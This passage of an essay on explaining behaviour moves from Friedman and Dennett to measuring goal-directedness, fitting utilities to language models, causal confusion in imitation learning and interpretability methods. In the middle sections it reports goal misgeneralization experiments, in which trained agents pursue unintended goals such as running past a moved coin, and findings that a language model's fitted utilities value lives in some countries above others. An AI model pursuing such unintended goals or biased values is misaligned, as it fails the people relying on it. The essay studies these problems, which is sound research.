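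Friedman begins with falling bodies. The standard formula describes a fall in a vacuum, but it also works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, though not for a feather. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and we can tell whether this is close enough to zero only by seeing how well the formula predicts. He concludes that we should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it was meant to cover, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

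Friedman applies this to behaviour using the example of an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he plays as if he knew the mathematics of the best angles and could calculate instantly. We don't believe he does any of this, but we expect the predictions to be good because someone who couldn't somehow get much the same results wouldn't be an expert. Similarly, firms behave as if they had worked out how to maximise their expected returns, because those that stray too far from this tend to go out of business. Friedman had little faith in asking businessmen how they decide, which he compared to asking people in their eighties how they account for their long lives.

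A writer in the online economics magazine Evonomics makes the usual objection that Friedman's comparison "tells us nothing about billiard players" and that Friedman's argument for it is circular. The objection is understandable. We call players experts because they make the shots, so we learn nothing new when a formula for making the shots describes what experts do. The formula doesn't explain how they make the shots, which is what someone who wanted to understand billiard players would ask.

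Friedman can fairly reply that he was trying to predict shots. He also accepts that a hypothesis that works for one purpose may not work for another. In his example, firms quote prices according to a shared system. The assumption that firms seek monopoly power by any means might correctly predict which industries adopt such a system, but that wouldn't necessarily let a prosecutor prove a conspiracy, because a court might want letters and memoranda. Similarly, an as-if model of the doctor is enough for a hospital planning how many test kits to buy. An auditor who wants to know why this doctor stopped may also need, like the prosecutor, more direct evidence.

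### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than Friedman, because he thinks that having beliefs consists in being predictable in the right way. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

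This seems to count too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and tailored the beliefs to fit, so we learned nothing new from the strategy. A fitted model may have the same fault if an analyst tests it only on the choices used to fit it, which is one reason to test it on fresh files.

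Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who knew enough physics could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without attributing beliefs to them. This suggests that we may be believers only from the point of view of creatures as limited as ourselves. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by telephone, but not see what that order has in common with the countless other movements and words that would have had the same effect on the market. For Dennett, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

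Critics have often suspected that this makes beliefs less than real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. He remarks that the comparison has drawn attacks from philosophers who think centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions and from others who think they are obviously real. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him describing an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs don't exist, although in practice we can't avoid talking about them. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that belief is perfectly objective.

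Block's conversation machine is the clearest counterexample to Dennett's definition of belief. Anyone could predict its replies by treating it as a sensible person, so by that definition it has beliefs, yet all it does is look up the next line. Dennett can reply that no such machine could exist. He argues that although his definition looks shallow, a system needs complex inner workings to meet it. If we gave a thermostat eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would need complicated internal states for us to keep predicting it by treating it as sensible. So for anything we are likely to meet, the predictive test and a test of inner workings should mostly agree. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner causes will still say that passing the predictive test is only evidence of the right inner workings.

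Dennett can accept that the doctor who obeys the clinic's rule differs from one who trusts her own judgement. If the head of the clinic changed the rule, the two would behave differently, and the best interpretation of each would reflect that. He disagrees with Davidson only about cases where two accounts of an agent predict everything she does and would do equally well. Dennett holds that there is then no further fact about which account is right, although he thinks such cases are practically negligible for human beings. He would interpret the doctor using her whole life, of which her files are a tiny part. She also explains the test to patients, argues with colleagues and decides what to do when her own child is ill, and any of these might show how far she trusts the test. So even if two models predict her files equally well, one interpretation of her may still predict the rest of her behaviour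 better.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement for AI systems, since many worries about these systems concern goals that nobody intended to give them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) examines how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour if we suppose that the system is pursuing a certain goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to find the goal that fits the behaviour best, whereas this paper is about how far the behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal at all.

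In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it can go towards the cheese or away from it. The supposed utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that wanted the cheese might still be clumsy, so they consider agents at every level of competence. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still earning that much utility on average, in order to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision, these policies have the form

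π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where d is the decision, s is what the agent observes and β is how strongly it favours the better option. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n)

Here π is the agent's actual behaviour, E_π is the average over that behaviour, and n is the number of options. The first term is the accuracy of the best prediction the goal allows, and the second is the accuracy of giving every option the same probability.

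Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, or 0.69, which makes the predicted probability 80% too. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
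| 100% | No upper limit | 0.69 |
| 0% | No lower limit | 0.69 |

Choosing the best β keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utility function. If MacDermott and colleagues had fixed β at 1, a mouse that always went for the cheese would have scored better with utilities of 2 and −2 than with 1 and −1, although both describe the same preference. Choosing the best β also produces the odd last line of the table, where a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always seeks it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

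The measure is, sensibly, zero for random behaviour and for any goal that the agent cannot affect. But Davidson's problem still applies. If a lamp always hangs above the cheese, a mouse that runs to the lamp scores 0.69 for wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decision affects next week only through what happens tomorrow, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. They see this as useful because one needn't look far ahead to find evidence of a goal. But someone seeking the agent's reason can't tell from a high score whether the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a step to something else.

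When nobody knows what the goal might be, the method searches a set of utilities for the one with the highest score, so the result depends heavily on the size of the set. If the set includes every utility that depends on the doctor's test results and actions, one of them will reward her for doing exactly what she does. A doctor who always acts the same way after the same results will then get the maximum score, log 3 (about 1.10) for each choice among three actions, whatever her habits are. MacDermott and colleagues keep the measure informative by requiring the user to specify which outcomes the utility may depend on.

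### Is the goal in the mouse?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples are meant to show technical faults. In one, there is no cheese, so the mouse does as well by wandering at random as by any other strategy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They worry that we would have to count any behaviour in these worlds as perfectly goal-directed. But MEG is zero in both, because when every action earns the same, the supposed goal predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese, and say the answer for the black hole depends on how one formalises it.

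The exact goal is harder to identify. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. Similarly, someone playing tennis may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all these goals for the mouse predict the same run and get the same score. A richer environment would separate some of them, but there are always more precise versions to distinguish.

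They also point out that the method models one agent in a world that doesn't react to it. If two mice in the corridor can watch each other and the first turns away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first expects the second to think. Methods for such problems exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where anyone can use the measure, though there may still be something to measure in other cases.

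Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers could avoid these difficulties by looking for goals inside the system, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and because a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may only be aware of looking for something yellow. In an experiment, they also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance.

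The experiment is weak evidence that the goals aren't there. The weights determine how a network sorts anything it is given, so running it on both tasks would presumably show which one it had learned. The experiment shows that two kinds of detector failed to identify the task from the raw numbers. It is also a stretch to call sorting points into two groups a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. They base this partly on Dennett, who holds that several interpretations can be equally good, and contrast him with Davidson, who holds that a reason is a state of the agent that causes the action. But Dennett explicitly rejects the idea that belief is in the eye of the beholder. Once researchers have specified the options, the outcomes and the utility, the mouse's score of 0.19 is a fact about how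 well a certain hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the mouse doesn't determine these choices, and that a score of 0.19 for cheese therefore doesn't show that the mouse contains a desire for cheese. They don't reject such measures altogether, but want researchers to state their assumptions and study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations.

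### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika and colleagues made a bolder claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times over, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In the statistical model they used, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μₓ with a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

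where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently, so that one set of utilities fitted their answers better, and they concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. In the result that attracted the most attention, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put a higher value on lives in some countries than in others.

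This is worth taking seriously by Dennett's standard, because the consistency is a real pattern. Random answers would not fit any set of utilities well. Mazeika and colleagues also report that they could estimate an outcome's utility from the activity inside a network, which goes beyond what an as-if description requires. However, a network may carry information about how good an outcome sounds without that information causing its choices.

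*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions how stable the pattern is. It found that language models' stated preferences vary considerably with how the question is presented, and that small changes of method can change the result of an evaluation. Fitting utilities can also make a weak preference look strong. Suppose a model chooses to save a person from country A over one from country B 55% of the time. If both utilities have a spread of 1, they differ by only 0.18. But if the model is not very sensitive to numbers, so that saving N people adds just 0.1 × log N to the utility, it would take almost six people from B to make up the difference. Someone could then report that the model values one life from A as much as six from B, even though it only slightly favoured A in a forced choice.

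Even perfectly stable answers would not settle Davidson's question. A model might choose consistently because it pursues the outcomes it chooses, or because it has learned how a certain sort of person answers questionnaires. In the second case, it might not act on the same preferences when given a task.

### Which standard INTERPOLE needs

In their simulations, Hüyük and colleagues could test INTERPOLE against Davidson's standard because they had programmed the doctors themselves. Their program computed a belief after each result and used it to choose the next action, so the belief was a cause of the announcement. When INTERPOLE recovered these beliefs, including those of the doctor who trusted her test too much, it recovered real causes of the doctors' choices. But the method assumes from the start that beliefs cause actions, and estimates only what the beliefs are. From her files, it would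 describe the doctor who follows the clinic's rule in the same way as one who makes up her own mind.

For the Alzheimer's records, *Explaining by Imitating* claims only to describe how doctors "effectively" behave, so a weaker standard seems appropriate. Friedman's would be the natural choice, but it requires good predictions, and INTERPOLE predicted scans only slightly better than chance. Dennett's standard is no easier to meet. The doctors clearly have beliefs, but on his view, which beliefs they have depends on which interpretation best predicts their behaviour. A few MRI orders per patient, poorly predicted, can hardly identify that interpretation.

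The fitted beliefs might still be useful as a standard for comparing groups of patients, as Hüyük and colleagues intend. But their audit of individual decisions needs more than an as-if description. When they count a diagnosis as belated because a doctor skipped a scan, an as-if reading implies only that this case departed from the usual pattern. If a hospital then told the doctor she had underestimated the value of a scan, it would be making a claim about her reasons. She may have been exactly as unsure as the model implies and known that a scan would help, but not ordered one because the patient couldn't bear to lie in the scanner.

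## Testing an explanation by changing the situation

A hospital could find out why the doctor skipped that scan by buying a scanner with open sides. If she skipped it because the patient was frightened of being enclosed, she should now order scans for such patients. If she underestimated how much she could learn from a scan, the new machine should not change what she orders. The hospital can't tell which explanation is right from her existing files, because the scan would be missing from them either way.

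### What would have happened otherwise

Questions of this kind are the basis of a theory of explanation from the philosopher Jim Woodward. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if certain conditions had been different. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire, whose strength is

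E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. One can deduce the strength of the field from this formula, as Hempel's theory requires. But the formula also implies that twice the charge would give twice the field, that twice the distance would halve it, and that an iron wire would do the same as a copper one. Woodward thinks that information of this sort is both necessary and sufficient for an explanation. A generalisation that supplies it can explain even if nobody would call it a law of nature, so one doctor's habit might qualify.

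The barometer is an obvious difficulty. If its reading hadn't fallen, there would probably have been no storm, yet the reading doesn't explain the storm. Woodward replies that we should consider only changes brought about by an intervention, as when somebody turns the dial by hand. His definition has three main conditions:

- the intervention is wholly responsible for the change in the factor;
- it affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor;
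- it isn't correlated with the outcome's other causes.

One doctor stops testing at a lead of two because the head of the clinic said so, and a colleague stops there because she is sure enough by then. If the head changes the rule to a lead of three, only the obedient doctor will test again after two negatives. But if the head also explains that the test is worse than everybody thought, the colleague might become less confident and test again too. The experiment would then no longer distinguish the two doctors, because it would have changed what the colleague believes about the test as well as the rule.

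The definition of an intervention mentions causes, so we can't use it to explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but denies that it makes the test circular. To find out whether the rule affects the doctor, the analyst needs to know what changed the rule and what else the change affected, but doesn't need to know beforehand whether the rule affects her.

A relationship that survives interventions is "invariant". Woodward's example of one that doesn't is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". This may be true, but putting another coin in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. He also distinguishes invariance from breadth, since a generalisation may correctly describe many systems and still fail when someone intervenes. For example, the doctor's requests for the next file wouldn't cause her announcements even if every doctor in the country made such requests.

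In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) argues that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered various factors, including psychological states such as beliefs. One could therefore test INTERPOLE's account of the doctor, which implies that she would stop at a different point if her confidence changed and everything else stayed the same. A lecture on the test's error rates might change her confidence in this way, provided that it didn't also frighten her into being more careful.

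### Brake lights and other false causes

In the doctor's files, most of these factors change together. When she announces "healthy", she has two more negatives than positives, she is 69% sure, the clinic's rule is satisfied and she has asked for the next file. A thousand more files from the same clinic would show the same pattern.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a standard illustration of the danger. An engineer trains a network to drive by copying a human driver. The training images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and it copies the recorded driving very well but drives badly on the road. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

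Invented numbers show how the first network could look so good. Suppose the record has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each. A clone that brakes whenever the light is already on makes one mistake at the start of each braking episode and one at the end, so it is right in 99% of frames. When it drives by itself, the light is off at the start and nothing turns it on, so the clone never brakes.

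De Haan and colleagues used the driver with the dashboard light as an illustration, and ran their experiments on five simpler tasks: getting a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two sets of networks on the same demonstrations, giving one set the usual information and the other the expert's previous action as well. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded moves better than the other networks but scored fewer points when they played.

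They also found the pattern in earlier work by Wang and others, who had trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on new recordings than a network without that history (0.83 against 0.99). But it scored only 145 for distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision figures vary widely, and the history might have done harm in some other way. Still, anyone who chose the network that better predicted the driver would have chosen the one that drove worse.

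To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues listed the factors that might influence the expert. Each factor either influences the expert or doesn't, so n factors give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained a single network to imitate the expert while hiding random selections of factors from it, with an extra input indicating which factors were visible. The trained network could then act according to any of the possible sets. For Pong, they first compressed the screen to 30 numbers, which gives over a billion possible sets. That was too many to try individually, so they gave each factor its own weight and estimated the weights from a small number of trials.

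They ran these trials in two ways. In one, they found the situations in which versions of the network acted most differently, and asked the expert what to do there. In the other, they let the versions act and recorded the total reward each one earned. On the valley and hopping tasks, both methods picked out the true causes, and the second needed only tens of runs. On the Atari games, asking the expert didn't help, but in Pong and UpNDown the second method matched networks trained without the misleading number.

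However, the second method is less suitable for explaining an expert than for replacing one, because it looks for the factors that a successful policy should use. If the doctor let a patient's accent influence her diagnosis, a clone that ignored accents would probably do better, so the search would exclude accent even though it was a cause of her diagnosis. In these experiments, the experts were good at their tasks, so the factors that influenced them were also the useful ones. To explain an expert who has bad habits, the analyst has to test the expert.

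The method also needs the right list of factors. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs on the valley task so that each number mixed true and false causes, the average reward from expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A cause might also be missing from the record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden factor behind both the braking and the light. If the record omits the pedestrian, the method can't identify her as the cause by choosing among the recorded factors.

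Later researchers tried to rely on less access to the expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change only the state in which a task begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an observation that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025), which still describes causal confusion as a common problem, uses records of where people looked to train the clone to attend to the same things.

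Inferring a goal instead of a policy doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and others in which programs learned rewards for three robot tasks from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. The programs learned to reward accidental features as if people wanted them, even with large numbers of comparisons.

### An agent that runs past its coin

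An agent can also learn a false goal from rewards alone, without demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first experiments designed to show this. They trained a program on a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to reach it reliably.

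When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program usually ran on to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so the change hadn't simply made it play badly. This is evidence against the explanation an observer would naturally have given before the change, that the program was trying to get the coin.

How often the program gets the coin is a poor measure of this, because the coin is sometimes in its way. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained this way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline program. The small difference could easily come from the trained program's skill at staying alive. The test therefore needs a comparison with an agent that doesn't seek the coin.

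Moving the coin rules out one goal but leaves others. The program's goal might have been to go right or to reach the wall, which amounted to the same thing in every level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, as we would expect if its goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall.

During training, one part of the program chose the actions while another, called the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference. It would therefore be misleading to say that the program as a whole had one goal. Yau and colleagues' idea of inferring an agent's intended outcomes from its learned values might have identified the wall as the goal here, even though the program's actions suggested a goal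 beyond it.

In another experiment, a program learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the red line was in the way. So the program had learned to follow colour rather than shape, though its training rewarded both equally. In a third game, a program earned points by opening chests with keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

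Changing the situation can also help distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. Langosco and colleagues considered a small grid in which a program had learned to reach a certain square. They calculated how probable its path would be if it were heading for some square, and how probable under policies with no goal. When they moved the target, one program still went to the old square, and its path was about eight million times as probable with a goal as without one. Another program had memorised a route. It got stuck when they moved its starting point, and they calculated only a 7% chance that it had a goal. The calculation is practical only in very small worlds, but it is a rough version of Bennett's test of whether an agent can reach the same end by different movements.

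Training in more varied situations reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result, and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere. Similarly, a few files from a clinic where circumstances varied may reveal more about a doctor than thousands from a clinic where circumstances stayed the same.

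These tests can't rule out every rival goal. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's distinction between two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal a reward. Sometimes two rewards have led to the same behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as with the coin and the right-hand end, and an experiment can separate them. In other cases the rewards lead to the same behaviour in every situation, for instance because one is twice the other. Changing the clinic also couldn't expose the doctor who wants to be wrong but plans as badly as possible.

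One could use the same approach on the language models that seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. An experimenter might ask a model to divide a relief budget between two disasters, then swap the names of the countries and keep every other word. If the model pursues the outcomes it chose in the questionnaire, it should give more to a disaster when that disaster is in the country it favoured. If it only learned how a certain sort of person answers questionnaires, the swap might make no difference. But changing the prompt can break Woodward's second condition. For example, a country's name might affect the answer through its association with news reports. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test with different pairs of countries and different wording.

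### Stand-ins that fail on new cases

Researchers who want to understand a network often study a simplified version of it. They check that the simplified version gives the same answers as the network, then explain how the simplified version works. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined whether the two still give the same answers in unfamiliar situations.

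Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on strings of brackets, such as ([]{}), in which every bracket has to close in the right order. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the opening bracket it matches. It does this using an attention head, a component that determines which earlier symbols the network draws on. The researchers compressed the numbers that the head used for this search, keeping only the directions in which those numbers varied most.

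The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets, even when it kept as few as four dimensions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The compression seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and to lose finer distinctions that the original needed for harder cases.

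A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the symbol with the highest score, instead of dividing its attention among several. This version matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns. But when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone relying on the simplified version would therefore have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

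They repeated the study with models trained to predict the next character in Java programs. One head apparently helped to copy words that had appeared earlier. When they simplified this head, the model's predictions matched the original's on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it hadn't been trained on. There was no such gap with more deeply nested Java programs. An explanation may therefore hold under one change and fail under another, so an analyst should test it on the kind of change he wants to make predictions about.

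Friedman and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in neuroscience. Researchers used to study the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Some of its cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and nobody could have discovered this using bars and grids.

This is also a reason for caution when an imitation is said to reveal causes. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the values that a game-playing network gave to its actions, then used the tree to calculate the causal effect of features such as the distance between a bird and a pillar. They point out that the tree could yield many different causal relations unless the data single out one set of features. Even with the right features, changing the tree's input shows only how the tree responds. To learn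 how the network responds, one has to change the network's input as well.

### Right answers by another route

Many philosophers would want more than a correct account of how outputs depend on inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, those who think explanations describe mechanisms point out that a trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how it works. Some of them want as much relevant detail as possible, while their critics think leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Researchers can at least look for the mechanism in a neural network, because they can inspect and alter every part.

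A transcoder is a simplified replacement for part of a network. It receives the same input as the original part and learns to predict that part's output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret these features. But a transcoder might get the same result as the original by a different method, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case in which this happens.

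The original takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs. It treats each number separately, using

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Trained on varied examples, a transcoder discovers the same method. Olah then repeated one example, a list that starts 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original has no such feature. The transcoder gained from it because training penalised active features, and this one did the work of three.

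Suppose, to simplify, that the new feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and gives the result as the answer in all three places.

| First three inputs | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The two agree perfectly on the repeated list, but a small change to the first number reveals that the transcoder makes each answer depend on all three inputs. Olah's proposed remedy uses this fact. The Jacobian of a function is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Olah added a penalty during training for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's:

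‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

This removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted. In effect, the penalty requires the transcoder to respond as the original does to many tiny interventions. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. He also doubts that one should match the Jacobian perfectly in a real network, where the same neurons often serve several features.

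*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented in 2026, found a related fault in a tool that replaces several layers together. In a small model whose workings the researchers knew, the tool could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations and still match the model's behaviour. If it did this to a network that first worked out how likely a patient was to be healthy and then chose an action, the replacement might connect the test results directly to the action and omit the probability.

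Cutting a network down to the parts that seem to matter is also risky, because the choice of what to remove may create a working mechanism instead of finding one the network already used. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar methods found parts that performed well on visual tasks even in a network with random weights.

### Swapping the inside of one case into another

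Causal abstraction is a formal way to check a proposed mechanism. The analyst writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to parts of the network, and tests whether changing those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts.

The algorithm proposed for the network trained to imitate the doctor who waits for a lead of two stores the lead, adding 1 for a negative result and subtracting 1 for a positive. To test this explanation, an analyst runs the network on two patients, the first with one positive result (a lead of −1) and the second with one negative result (a lead of 1). He copies the numbers that supposedly represent the lead from the second run into the first, then gives the first patient a negative result. Without the swap, the lead would be 0 and the network would test again. If he has found the right numbers, the lead is now 2 and the network should output "healthy".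 The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

This is a much harder test than copying the doctor's choices, because the algorithm has to predict what happens in states the network would not have reached by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether only one algorithm can pass, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had learned the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

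Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network. Altogether, they found 159 ways to match one of the algorithms to the network's parts with 100% accuracy. They also worked in the other direction, first finding sets of parts that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. They found 85 such sets, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

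The problem got worse in larger networks. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

These numbers make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, even though a network might really store the same information twice. The tasks are also tiny. XOR has only four possible combinations of inputs, so few swaps could expose a wrong algorithm, just as a few short files weren't enough to tell the informed doctor from the trusting one. When networks had to learn several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues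 admit that large language models may behave differently, but think that somebody would have to show why.

They suggest that the accuracy score is partly at fault because it doesn't fully implement causal abstraction. The full theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. An analyst who uses the score alone can ignore anything his algorithm doesn't include.

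Another weakness is that the analyst is free to choose how to match variables to parts of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the analyst may use any mathematical function to translate the network's numbers into the algorithm's variables. In its experiments, such translations reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. The translation itself can produce the match, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners could turn any reward into any behaviour. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but a network may store information in a form that a linear translation can't recover.

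If several explanations survive testing, whether that is a problem depends on how they will be used. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's mechanics or with Hamilton's, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. A researcher who tells a hospital that its program "checks the probability first" is claiming more than an ability to predict or control the program, and should test the rival algorithms before making that claim.

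### A person known only from records

Nobody can copy a belief from one doctor's head into another's. An analyst can run many of the other tests with a doctor who is willing to help, but few with only her files.

| Test | Program | Cooperative doctor | Doctor known only from files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one observation | Yes | With invented cases | No |
| Change the surroundings | Yes | Sometimes | Only if they changed at the time |
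| Swap an internal state | Yes | No | No |

For the first test, the analyst could show the doctor two invented cases that differ in one detail and ask what she would do in each. This is the human version of the queries de Haan and colleagues put to their experts. She might answer more carefully than she acts on a busy afternoon, so it would help to include cases like the ones in her files and check whether her answers match what she did.

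An analyst who has only files must rely on changes that happened without an experiment. Woodward's definition of an intervention doesn't require an experimenter, so a purely natural process can count if it meets the conditions. For example, the clinic might have switched to a test that is wrong for only 10% of patients, and later gone back to the old test at twice the price. The lead of two, the 65% threshold and the weighing of costs predict different choices across those two periods, so a few files from each period could distinguish the three accounts, while years of files from an unchanging clinic could not.

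The analyst has to find out why each change happened. If the clinic bought the better test because a new head had arrived, and the new head also told doctors to hurry, the third condition fails. He also needs to know what the doctor was told. If nobody told her the new test was more accurate, her beliefs and behaviour might have stayed the same, even if confidence normally made her stop.

Computer logs may offer evidence similar to the gaze data in *GABRIL*. If the log shows that the doctor never opened the page with a patient's family history, and nobody told her about it, that history can't have influenced her. If she did open the page, the history may or may not have influenced her.

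For the doctor who skipped a scan, the analyst could compare her orders for frightened patients before and after the open scanner arrived. Ideally, it would have arrived for a reason unconnected with her patients, such as the old one wearing out. But INTERPOLE's data don't record which patients were frightened, so the analyst would have to check whether the doctors' notes did.
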